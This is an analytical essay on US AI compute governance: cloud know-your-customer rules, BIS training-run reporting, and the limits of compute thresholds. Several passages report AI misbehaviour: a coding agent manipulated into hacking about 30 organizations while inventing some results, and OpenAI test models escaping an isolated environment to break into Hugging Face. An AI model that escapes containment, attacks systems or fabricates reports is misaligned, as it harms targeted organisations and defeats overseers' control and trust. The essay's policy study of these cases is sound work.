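Commerce had asked for comments on Trump's order in 2021 and received 21. Most commenters who addressed costs expected them to be substantial. Some doubted that identity checks would stop hackers, who are used to hiding their identities, and others expected foreign customers to move to foreign cloud companies to avoid special measures. Several raised concerns about European and Californian privacy law. BIS addressed some of these objections by leaving out foreign subsidiaries, letting providers design their own programs and offering exemptions. The commenters were responding to an order about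 hacking, two years before the training reports existed, so they were not assessing those reports.

Lawyers criticized the 2024 text as too broad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* warned that the definition of a large model could cover every sufficiently large model, even if it had nothing to do with hacking. Wilson Sonsini made a similar complaint about the definition of a provider. BIS had said that this definition included services such as domain name resolution, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Customers can't run their own software on such a service, let alone train a model, but the small companies that offer it would have had to set up identification programs.

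BIS took comments until April 29, 2024, but appears never to have finalized the rule. A March 2025 version of AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed it as a proposal. By then President Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110, which was the basis for the training reports and the reseller checks. The revocation did not cover his own 2021 order, so Commerce could probably still require providers to verify foreign customers.

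The November 2026 remote-access rule covers data centers abroad and customers from Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, so it does not replace the 2024 proposal, which covered American providers and every foreign customer. If a Chinese developer rents 50,000 H100s in Virginia today, neither rule requires the provider to report the training run.

### A threshold for every customer

Shortly before Biden signed the order, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed a different design in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Customers who used more than a threshold amount of computing power would have to be identified, whether or not they were American. Customers below the threshold would be exempt.

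| | 2024 proposal | Egan and Heim's design |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the provider verifies | Every foreign customer, however small | Every customer above a compute threshold |
| American customers | Exempt once the provider knows they are American | Same checks as foreigners |
| Reports to the government | Every covered foreign training run | Customers that match a "high-risk" profile |
| Refusing access | When the provider can't verify a foreign customer, or through special measures against hacking | Possible for anyone who breaks the scheme's rules |

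They suggested setting the first threshold at roughly the compute used to train leading models of the time, such as GPT-4. That would have covered only a handful of customers, so the checks could be much more thorough. Providers might collect the names of directors and board members, the nationality and date of birth of key people, and a short description of what the compute was for.

A customer's total computation grows as it uses the chips, so the provider needs to act before the customer reaches the threshold. Egan and Heim propose warnings at levels such as 50% and 80%. For example, if the threshold were the roughly 2.1 × 10^25 operations used to train GPT-4, a customer running 10,000 H100s at 40% utilization would reach it in 61 days. The provider would get its warnings on about day 31 and day 49, leaving 12 days after the second to finish the checks before it had to cut the customer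 off. It would usually know much earlier, because a customer has to reserve that many chips in advance.

Nationality still matters at a later stage of the design. Suggested signs of high risk include board members with significant ties to a "country of concern", and large data flows to or from one. An American laboratory and a Chinese one would go through the same identity checks, but the provider would be more likely to report the Chinese one. Another suggested sign, a request for far more computing power than today's leading models need, does not depend on nationality.

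Egan and Heim opposed banning Chinese customers. They argued that the United States has more control over rented chips than exported ones, since a provider can see how much compute a customer uses and shut off access at any time. A ban would give up that control and push Chinese companies toward Chinese suppliers. They recommended requiring a license only for providing large amounts of compute to companies on the US list of restricted firms.

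Many of the largest developers own their data centers or work closely with a company that does, so a rule about cloud customers could miss them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) therefore proposes a rule that also covers companies using their own chips. Providers would keep records on domestic customers at frontier scale, verify that developers have met their reporting duties, and in some cases deny computing power to those that have not. But a company that both owns the chips and trains the model would in effect be checking itself, so the government would need another way to confirm the company's figures.

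Both papers warn that customers could move to countries with weaker rules if the United States acted alone. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that governments or an international body require providers to deny unverified users any computing power above the threshold. This proposal comes closest to a universal limit on training runs, but it would need every country with large data centers to take part.

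### What a provider can see

A cloud provider can learn a good deal about a customer's work without reading their files. It knows how many chips the customer rents, of what type and for how long, because it needs this information for billing. It also knows how the chips are connected, because the customer has to order a suitable network.

Chip-hours give an upper limit on the number of operations. If a provider bills 70 million H100-hours, the chips could have performed at most about 2.5 × 10^26 operations at 16 bits. At 40% utilization, they would have performed about 10^26, but the provider has to measure or guess the utilization rate. Egan and Heim say that a whole project may use two to four times as much computing power as the final training run, because developers experiment first. The same bill could therefore cover a final training run of 10^26 operations or one with a quarter as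 many.

Telling training from inference is harder. In a large training run, thousands of chips work on one job and repeatedly exchange results, so they need fast connections and run day and night. Inference can run on many small groups of chips, and its load rises and falls with the number of users. Egan and Heim caution that a workload's purpose is not always clear and suggest research on network traffic. Heim and colleagues more confidently conclude that providers could probably detect frontier training and measure its size with data they already have.

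| What a regulator might ask | Can the provider tell without reading customer data? |
|---|---|
| How many chips, and for how long? | Yes |
| How many operations? | Roughly |
| Training or inference? | Probably |
| What data is the model learning from? | No |
| Did the developer run a particular safety test? | No |

A provider could help enforce a general threshold of 10^26 operations, but not the lower threshold of 10^23 operations that Executive Order 14110 set for biological models. A training run of 10^23 operations takes about 70,000 H100-hours and costs roughly $140,000. Many ordinary customers spend that much, and the provider can't tell a model trained on DNA from one trained on customer service calls.

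*Compute Monitoring*, an article in a Harvard law journal, warns that governments could go further and make providers open and disclose customer data to find out what the computing power is for. This would expose trade secrets, and some providers could not comply because they offer "confidential computing", in which the hardware keeps data hidden even from the machine's owner. Heim and colleagues hope that the same technology could eventually let a customer prove a specific fact, such as having run a safety test, without revealing anything else. That would answer the last question in the table, but it needs more research.

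### Splitting a run to stay below the threshold

Egan and Heim expect AI developers to try to avoid reporting by splitting training runs between cloud providers. Some bank customers in the United States do something similar, making several smaller cash transactions because banks must report those above $10,000 in a day. Training one model in two data centers at once is difficult, but a developer can easily train halfway with one provider, copy the weights to another, and continue. If the whole run takes 1.6 × 10^26 operations, each provider sees only 8 × 10^25. The 2024 proposal would have covered both halves if the providers knew about the plan, but the developer would have had no reason to tell them.

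Providers could catch this by comparing customers, but sharing that information with competitors may violate antitrust law. Egan and Heim suggest official guidance on what the law allows, and a cryptographic method that shows two companies which customers they have in common without revealing the rest. A developer could still use a different shell company for each half, so providers would also need to know who really owns their customers.

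Enforcement also matters. American regulators did not enforce the bank reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, reporting rose sharply, as did customers' efforts to avoid it.

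## Training-run reports as safety data and as intelligence

A report on a large training run shows a government who is building a powerful model, often before anyone can use it. Safety officials could ask whether the developer has tested the model and protected its weights. Intelligence and trade officials could use the same report to judge how fast a rival is advancing, or which companies to cut off from chips. The January 2024 cloud proposal raised this problem with reports on foreign customers. Later that year, BIS proposed a second set of reports, from American developers and cluster owners.

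### The September 2024 proposal

BIS published the proposal on September 11, 2024, to carry out the reporting provisions of Executive Order 14110. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) covered American citizens, permanent residents and companies, including the companies' foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. It would have required them to report training runs above 10^26 operations and clusters above 10^20 operations per second, the order's general thresholds. For clusters, BIS raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data center.

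Reporting would have worked as follows:

1. Every quarter, the company emails BIS a list of its large training runs and clusters, including those it plans for the next six months.
2. BIS sends the company questions, which it must answer within 30 days.
3. The company has 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to answer any follow-up questions.
4. A company with nothing new to report confirms this for seven quarters in a row, and can then stop.

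BIS had to ask about training plans, who held the model weights, how the company protected them, and the results of red-team tests (deliberate searches for flaws and dangerous behavior). It could also ask about anything else relevant to safety, reliability or national security. Bullock (2024) called this power "extremely broad and flexible" in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*.

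The legal basis was section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information on whether American industry can support the national defense. BIS had mostly used it for one-time surveys, including one of the AI industry in 1994. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, objected that the government should not use an emergency law for purposes unrelated to defense production. Bullock thought a legal challenge would probably fail, because the act's definition of national defense includes homeland security and critical infrastructure. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still listed the rule as a proposal that November, and no court had ruled on the question when President Trump revoked the underlying order two months later.

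Because of this legal basis, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had to explain why the military needed safety tests. It reasoned that weapons makers would build AI models into their products, so officials had to know which models were reliable and secure enough. It also wanted to know whether the government should stimulate development of particular models, and what adversaries might do with them. In the BIS announcement, by contrast, bureau head Alan Estevez spoke of understanding the "capabilities and security" of advanced AI and informing the government about emerging risks.

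### What each field reveals

| Field | Use to a safety regulator | Use to an intelligence analyst or trade official |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the developer and its owners | Shows who is responsible for the model | Shows ties to a rival government and suggests targets for trade restrictions |
| Location | Lets inspectors visit | Shows which sites to watch and whether chips have moved |
| Cluster size | Shows who could soon pass a training threshold | Helps compare countries' computing power and set chip limits |
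| Dates | Leaves time to prepare tests before release | Helps predict when a rival's next model will appear |
| Test results | Show dangerous abilities and failed safeguards | Show whether a military could use the model |
| Security measures | Show whether a thief could take the weights | Show which American models need more protection and which foreign ones are easy to steal |

BIS itself gave the military reasons for collecting test results and checking the security of American models. The other intelligence and trade uses are inferences from what such officials do, and nothing in the proposal shows that BIS planned to help anyone steal a foreign model.

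The fields in a report reveal more when combined. Suppose a report lists a cluster equivalent to 200,000 H100s and a training run from April 1 to June 30. At 40% utilization, that comes to about 6 × 10^26 operations. A safety regulator can tell from this that a model well above the threshold will be ready for testing in July. If the developer is foreign, an intelligence analyst can also tell roughly how the developer compares with its American competitors.

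The cloud providers' standard report on a foreign customer left out test results, the information a safety regulator needs most, but it would have given the United States what an intelligence analyst most wants to know about foreign developers. The lists of remote users that exporters of H200s to China must now give BIS are also more useful for intelligence than for safety.

### Candor, speed and secrecy

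Safety oversight depends on developers reporting problems with their own models. Often only the developer knows that a model behaved deceptively in a test, or how close a safeguard came to failing. Developers will describe such problems more fully if officials can't use the reports against them.

Under the September proposal, those descriptions would have gone to the agency that runs export controls. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order against Anthropic shows why that could matter. The company believed that a jailbreak demonstration had prompted the order. There is no public sign that the government learned of the jailbreak from a safety report, but other developers could reasonably conclude that they might lose their foreign customers if they fully described a weakness, and answer the next questionnaire as briefly as the law allows. This is an inference, since mandatory reporting never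 began.

The quarterly schedule was also too slow for emergencies. Suppose a company decides on April 20, five days after a reporting date, to train a model on 100,000 H100s starting May 1. At 40% utilization, it reaches 10^26 operations around May 30. Its next notification is due on July 15, and even if BIS sends questions that day, the company has until August 14 to answer. Officials might wait 11 weeks after the run for any test results. A run planned well in advance would be reported much sooner, but the proposal, unlike the California and New York laws, had no separate deadline for reporting a dangerous failure.

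A safety regulator and an intelligence agency may want to do opposite things with the same warning. If a training method makes models deceptive, a safety regulator would want to tell every developer that might use it, including those in other countries. An intelligence agency might prefer to keep quiet, because a warning can reveal how advanced American models are or how much Washington knows about foreign ones. The Defense Production Act bars officials from publishing or disclosing confidential answers unless the president finds that withholding them is contrary to the national defense. To share one company's test results with a foreign safety institute, BIS would probably have needed that finding or the company's permission.

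### What companies and privacy bodies objected to

American companies complained mostly about paperwork and leaks. BIS estimated that the reports would take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, said this "vastly underestimates" the work, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024) asked for annual reports. The cost complaint is weak because a run of 10^26 operations costs more than $100 million. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* agreed that compliance would be cheap by comparison.

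The complaint about leaks is stronger. A file listing where the most valuable weights are and how their owners protect them would be very useful to foreign spies, and BIS proposed to collect the first notifications by email. SIIA (2024), which represents software and information companies, warned that a hacker with access to an inbox could get both an encrypted attachment and the separate message containing its password. It wanted BIS to keep the data in an isolated system. Both trade groups also wanted assurance that the public could not obtain the reports through freedom-of-information requests.

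According to Bullock, Anthropic asked for less frequent reports and secure handling, and no leading developer opposed mandatory reporting in principle. OpenAI came closest to objecting to intelligence use, as it wanted BIS to use the information only to ensure that safe, reliable and effective AI remained available. The documented objections are therefore better evidence that American developers feared leaks than that they feared spying.

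The January cloud proposal prompted predictions that foreign customers would leave American providers. SIIA (2024) expected them to move their work to foreign providers or their own machines to avoid giving Washington confidential information. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) warned of a "CLOUD Act of AI reporting", a reference to the 2018 law that lets American authorities demand data that American providers hold abroad. It pointed out that France already cites fears of American access to justify cloud rules that shut out American companies. Both groups are American and were predicting how foreigners would react, and SIIA's members include cloud companies that stood to lose business. Their forecast is still plausible for British or French developers, who could buy advanced chips themselves, but Chinese developers had fewer alternatives.

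European data protection law would have affected only part of a report. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, finalized guidance on requests from foreign authorities in June 2025. The National Law Review's *EDPB Finalizes Guidelines on Data Transfers to Third Country Authorities* (2025) explains that such a request does not by itself give a company a legal basis for transferring personal data. The board did not discuss training reports. If its reasoning applies to them, it would cover the names and contact details of a customer's owners, but usually not chip counts, dates or test results. The EDPB also addresses cases where a foreign parent company asks its European subsidiary for data to satisfy the parent's government. BIS had largely avoided that situation by exempting foreign subsidiaries from the cloud rule.

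American privacy law was a more immediate obstacle. The civil liberties group CDT (2024) argued that the cloud reports had to comply with the Stored Communications Act, which restricts what providers may disclose about their customers. SIIA said the government could obtain a customer's name, address and payment details only through legal process, such as a subpoena. This objection does not seem to apply to the September proposal, under which developers would have reported on themselves.

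Fudan University in China also warned, in its paper on chip rules, that location-tracking requirements could let American regulators trace servers at research institutions in Europe and Asia. A Chinese university has an obvious interest in raising this objection, but location data would let Washington trace those servers, whatever its reason for collecting the data.

### Can one report serve both purposes?

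Safety and intelligence officials need many of the same facts, which is a good reason to collect them once despite these worries. A company that stores its weights badly creates a safety problem if a criminal steals them and an intelligence problem if China does. Both kinds of official also need to know if a test shows that a model can help make a biological weapon, and asking companies twice would double the paperwork. But collecting the facts once doesn't mean every official should see all of them. A trade official can count large clusters without reading how a safeguard failed, and a safety tester rarely needs to know who owns 25% of the company.

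A purpose limit would restrict what officials may do with a report as well as who may see it. The confidentiality clause in the Defense Production Act is weaker because it restricts only disclosure. BIS often conducts such surveys at the request of the Defense Department and other agencies, so it had good reason to expect military use. The commenters also wanted opposite limits. OpenAI's request would have tied the data to safe and reliable AI, while SIIA told BIS to collect only what its "national defense" concerns required. A strict safety-only limit might have undermined BIS's legal authority, which depended on defense. Congress could avoid that problem with a separate reporting law.

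Another safeguard is to send safety reports to a body with no power to punish the sender. American aviation has done this since 1976. Pilots report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons, and the aviation regulator generally cannot use the reports to penalize pilots. For AI, the closest American candidate is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to let it test their models, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). But the center is in the same department as BIS, so any separation would depend on the department's internal rules.

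The government has since given the intelligence agencies a larger role. In June 2026, President Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary program in which developers could give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before releasing it to other trusted partners. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. The NSA both defends American networks and spies on foreign ones, and it could use a model that finds software flaws for either purpose. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the program includes requirements on use and nondisclosure, which could work as a purpose limit. But Wilson Sonsini (2026) warns that developers may learn little about how the government evaluates their models, and can hardly challenge a designation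 based on classified evidence.

Separate reporting channels for employees would help with candor. In *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for*, Chaudhry (2024) proposed a confidential channel for workers at the covered companies, and IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* proposed a voluntary one for staff and third parties. An employee could then tell officials about a failed test that the company had described too favorably.

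Publishing totals instead of individual reports would let other countries learn from the data at less risk to each company. California must publish anonymized, combined information on safety incidents every year from 2027. But totals protect companies very little when few of them report. If only two have trained models above the threshold, each can subtract its own figure from the published total to get the other's. California's emergency services office may also pass individual incident reports to the federal government, so even a safety report filed with the state could reach an intelligence agency.

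### Nuclear safeguards and the AI Act

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has long had to collect sensitive reports from rival states. The EU faces a smaller version of this problem under the AI Act.

| | September 2024 proposal | Standard IAEA safeguards agreement | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | American developers and cluster owners | The state, using its facilities' records | Companies offering large models in the EU |
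| Who receives the report | The US export-control agency | An international agency | The European Commission |
| How much it may request | Anything relevant to safety or national security | The minimum it needs for safeguards | Only what is strictly necessary for its task |
| Sharing with other governments | Barred without a national-defense finding | Barred, except for what the agency's board needs | Allowed with foreign regulators under confidentiality agreements |

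Under the IAEA's standard agreement, a country reports changes in its nuclear material within 30 days of the end of the month in which they occur. If it considers a facility's design information especially sensitive, it can ask inspectors to study it on site instead of sending them a copy. AI developers could likewise show officials their security plans on site, which would leave less for a hacker to steal from the government. The IAEA can also publish summaries of countries' nuclear material if the countries concerned agree.

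Accident warnings go through a different channel from nuclear material accounts, so the accounts can stay secret while the warnings travel quickly. A convention adopted in 1986, after the Chernobyl disaster, requires a state to promptly notify any country that a serious radioactive release could affect. The September proposal put questions about clusters, security plans and failed tests into one confidential questionnaire. Splitting it would have let BIS share urgent test failures while keeping the cluster details and security plans secret.

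The nuclear comparison is weak because countries accepted safeguards by treaty and report on their own facilities, while under the cloud proposal the United States would have collected reports on other countries' companies without their governments' agreement and offered nothing in return. Formal separation can also fail. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used a United Nations weapons inspection commission to eavesdrop on Iraq. Iraq had already stopped cooperating with the commission, which the Security Council replaced that December.

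The AI Act requires authorities to delete data once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. It does not expressly forbid intelligence agencies from seeing the reports, and it leaves national security to the member states. But it allows reciprocal reporting, in which the Commission and a foreign regulator exchange confidential information about each other's developers. The U.S. government's *USG Comments on EDPB Guidance on GDPR Art 48* (2025) made a related point about fairness, noting that EU law also lets member states order companies to produce electronic evidence stored abroad. A full exchange would have been difficult if BIS had adopted its September proposal, though, because BIS would probably have needed a presidential finding or the developer's permission to send an American company's test results to the Commission. The Commission could have sent Washington a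 European developer's results under a confidentiality agreement.

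## Can one compute threshold mark both military value and catastrophic danger?

A training-compute threshold can produce false alarms, which are models above it that should be below, and misses, which are models below it that should be above. Which models should be above depends on the aim. Strategic denial targets models that would give a rival a military advantage, while risk reduction targets models that could cause a catastrophe, whoever builds them. One threshold works for both aims only if these are mostly the same models and they take more compute to train than all others.

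### Four kinds of system

Some systems matter a great deal for one aim and hardly at all for the other:

| | Low catastrophic potential | High catastrophic potential |
|---|---|---|
| High military value | Image models that find vehicles in drone video, such as those of the Pentagon's early Project Maven | General frontier models, such as Claude Mythos 5 |
| Low military value | Commercial recommender systems, such as TikTok's | Specialized biology models, such as Evo 2 |

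The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video, a job that small models can do. The largest version of YOLOv8, a popular object detector from 2023, performs about 258 billion operations per image, and roughly three times as many per image during training. Training it with 500 passes through a standard set of 118,000 images takes about 4.6 × 10^19 operations. One H100 at 40% utilization could do that in 32 hours, which would cost about $64 at $2 an hour. Sastry and colleagues concede that governments will probably need other tools for specialized military AI.

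In February 2025, the nonprofit Arc Institute published Evo 2, a model trained on DNA instead of text. It has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters, using about 2.2 × 10^24 operations. That September, researchers at Arc and Stanford reported using Evo models to design 16 working viruses that infect bacteria. Those viruses are harmless to people, and Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data. The table's "High" rating therefore describes what a model of this kind could do more than what the published Evo 2 can do. Diseases are slow and hard to aim, which limits their use on a battlefield but would not deter a group that wanted to kill indiscriminately.

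With a threshold of 10^26 operations, the errors look like this:

| System | Training operations | Result for denial | Result for risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone-video detector | About 5 × 10^19 | Miss | Correctly below |
| Evo 2 | About 2 × 10^24 | Correctly below | Miss, if such models are dangerous |
| Frontier models that took less than 10^26 | Below 10^26 | Miss | Miss |
| Grok-3 (February 2025) | About 4.6 × 10^26, by Epoch AI's estimate | Probably a false alarm by now | Probably a false alarm by now |

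Lowering the threshold cannot fix the problem in the first row, because a rule that covered $64 training runs would cover student projects. Covering Evo 2 is more feasible, but a general threshold low enough to do so would also cover DeepSeek V3 and many other models. The third row is the most worrying, because frontier models are the ones that matter for both aims. Until recently, most people assumed such models were well above 10^26.

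### What a military gains from large models

In the war with Iran that began in February 2026, the US military used Maven, by then a Palantir targeting system, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision, but did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in a strike that hit a school. These reports suggest that the US military wanted a frontier model in its targeting system, but they don't show how much the model added to what smaller image models could already do.

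The evidence for espionage is better. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group tricked Anthropic's coding agent into attacking about 30 organizations, and the agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The agent broke into only a few, and it invented some results, so the human operators had to check them. It still gave the group the labor of many skilled hackers.

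That group used an American model instead of training its own, so no training threshold on Chinese companies, however low, would have stopped it. The same is true of a military that downloads an open model. At 8 bits per parameter, the 2.8 trillion parameters of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 fill the memory of 35 H100s. A Chinese company renting 760 H100s, roughly the limit in the November 2026 remote-access rule, could hold about 20 copies without a license. Training compute gives some indication of how useful a general model is to a military, but very little indication of which militaries can use it.

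### Frontier models below 10^26

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on December 4, 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses, and credited better algorithms for many recent gains.

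In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) points out that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replies there that "most" leaves room for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. That seems likely enough that we can't conclude the whole frontier is below 10^26. But at least one of the frontier-advancing models below 10^26 is very likely better than Grok-3, and if so, Anthropic got more capability from less than a quarter of Grok-3's compute within two years.

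The disclosed training compute is also well below the long-term trend. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) reported that the compute used for leading models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. Training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations in early 2023, so a model on that trend would take about 4 × 10^27 by December 2026. Some of Anthropic's best models took less than a fortieth of that.

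OpenAI has published a different measurement, the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* by its chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Perplexity is the same measure on another scale.

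OpenAI tested 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The second line covers less than a year and only one company's code, so the ratio could easily change. The fit plots loss against release date, not compute, so it cannot separate better algorithms from larger training runs.

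The thresholds are missing strong models because developers have become better at training, including pretraining. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that rules based on the scale of pretraining would lose their target if pretraining stopped producing gains and companies turned to other methods. Caputo was right about the rules but partly wrong about the reason. Several leading developers were reportedly disappointed with their latest large runs at the time, but pretraining did not stall, as Raschka (2026) concludes from OpenAI's data in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*.

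### Reinforcement learning, distillation and longer answers

Developers can also improve a model a great deal after pretraining with little extra compute. DeepSeek made R1, released in January 2025, by applying reinforcement learning to V3. This took about 147,000 H800 hours, or 5.5% of the time spent on V3's main training run. The score on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 39% to 80%.

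DeepSeek then tried distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers. It fine-tuned a small model, with 32 billion parameters, on 800,000 examples, most of them written with R1's help, and the model scored 73%. The same small model scored only 47% when DeepSeek applied large-scale reinforcement learning to it directly instead.

Mathematical skill is not dangerous in itself, and more compute still improved other abilities. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took about 18 times as many operations to train as R1. It scored only 37% on AIME 2024, a mathematics exam, but 63% on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall on which R1 scored 30%. Someone planning an attack might need reasoning, knowledge or both, so even an exact count of operations would not show which of the two models is more dangerous.

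Training thresholds also leave out inference compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model trained below a threshold could match those above it if its user lets it work for long enough. But it also says a GPT-4-level model probably couldn't make good use of 100,000 times the usual inference compute, because getting past each plateau in performance takes a lot of research.

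Evidence from hacking tests bears more directly on danger. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in March 2026 that raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased the attack steps it completed by up to 59%. Any user with a little money can do that. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an official British estimate that a full attempt at such a simulated attack cost about £65. By the same estimate, the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best model 18 months earlier.

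### How far behind are open Chinese models?

The British and American government tests of Kimi K3 in July 2026 give two more measures of its distance from the strongest closed models:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Average progress through a 32-step network attack | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Full control of a target program, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 20 on average |

Woodward and Rogoyski report these results and describe the gap as real but narrowing. Its apparent size depends on the test. K3 got 60% as far through the network as the American models, but it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in. The second result matters more for a military attacking well-defended systems, but the first is alarming enough for a badly defended hospital facing a criminal attack, since anyone can download K3.

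Training K3 could well have taken fewer than 10^26 operations. If K3 uses about 3% of its parameters for each token, as Moonshot's earlier K2 did, and Moonshot trained it on 30 trillion tokens, the run took about 1.6 × 10^25 operations. Both assumptions are guesses, but if they are right, K3 would be above the European threshold and far below the American ones.

Distillation makes the Chinese gap depend partly on American companies. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distill and worse algorithms to steal. This is plausible, and DeepSeek's own experiment shows how well distillation works. But distillation also means that a Chinese model's training compute may leave out much of the work behind its abilities, because an American company did it.

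### The argument over a first filter

Heim and Koessler make the best-known case for training-compute thresholds. Training compute predicts loss, loss partly predicts capability, and capability partly predicts risk. Because these links are imperfect, Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy for risk", but they defend it for practical advantages that better proxies lack. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the developer's secrets. Compute also rises with cost, so a threshold spares small companies.

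They therefore want thresholds to serve only as a first filter. Because compute is a crude measure, crossing the threshold should trigger only a notification and tests, and the test results should determine which safeguards the developer needs.

Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, argued against thresholds the same year. As quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Hooker called the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler replied that this criticism lacked nuance about the purpose of thresholds, which serve as a filter and so don't have to measure risk precisely.

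Later results have undermined Heim and Koessler's forecasts more than their main proposal. They expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, and thought post-training improvements were unlikely to let a model skip several generations of scaling. A few months later, R1 did almost that in mathematics. They also advised counting only pretraining compute, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total and, in almost every case they knew of, at most about 14%. But in July 2025, xAI indicated that it had used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pretraining, so the California and New York laws were right to count both.

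Hooker's prediction has held up well for the 10^26 threshold, which is a bad filter because it lets frontier models through. But that threshold can be fixed, and the prediction is weaker as an argument against thresholds in general, because 10^25 still separates frontier models from nearly everything else. Anthropic has recommended since June that rules for large developers start at 10^25. McCandlish, who has seen Anthropic's real numbers, did not propose dropping compute thresholds, but said that rules should also consider a model's abilities and how fast AI is accelerating research.

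### How a proxy stops working

A compute threshold can stop covering dangerous models even if no one tries to evade it. Suppose a government sets its threshold at 10^26 operations because it finds that training a dangerous model currently takes that much compute. If better algorithms cut the compute needed by two-thirds each year, training an equally dangerous model would take about 1.1 × 10^25 operations after two years, and the threshold would no longer cover it.

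A fixed threshold also produces false alarms, because old models stay above it after newer ones overtake them. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 81 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, many of which will be obsolete. A regulator could end up supervising more models overall but fewer of those it was worried about.

A compute threshold becomes a less reliable indicator of a model's capabilities when developers benefit from staying below it. They can distill a larger model, shift compute from pretraining to inference, or put more effort into algorithms. Nvidia similarly designed its H20 chip to fall just under the export limits. Developers have more reason to do this when the consequences of crossing a threshold are stricter, so a threshold that works tolerably for notifications might work badly as a ban.

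The errors can also arise where no formal threshold applies. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that courts and regulators might still treat training compute as a sign of risk under existing law. A developer could then cite a small training run as evidence that it had been careful, even if the run was small only because its training methods were efficient.

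Some failures aren't caused by the threshold. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several models it was testing with reduced safeguards had escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski blame OpenAI for failing to isolate the test. It could have done so regardless of how much compute the models used. Their explanation is more convincing than McCandlish's, reported by IT之家, that the incident was left unregulated because the rules relied solely on the 10^26 threshold. It isn't clear how McCandlish could know that, since Anthropic says it can't see other developers' training figures.

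### Several thresholds instead of one

Setting different thresholds for different kinds of models, as Executive Order 14110 did with its lower threshold for biology, could address this, but Heim and Koessler were unsure that it works. Specialized biology tools need about 100 times less compute than general models, so many laboratories can afford to train them, and their abilities depend more on data quality. A low threshold would cover plenty of harmless protein research. It might still be worth using to require a short notification, but not an expensive safety audit.

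*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests adding a second, lower threshold for systems that use a lot of compute when they answer. This would be hard to apply because the amount of inference compute depends on the user. The same weights could go from below the threshold to above it when a customer pays for longer answers.

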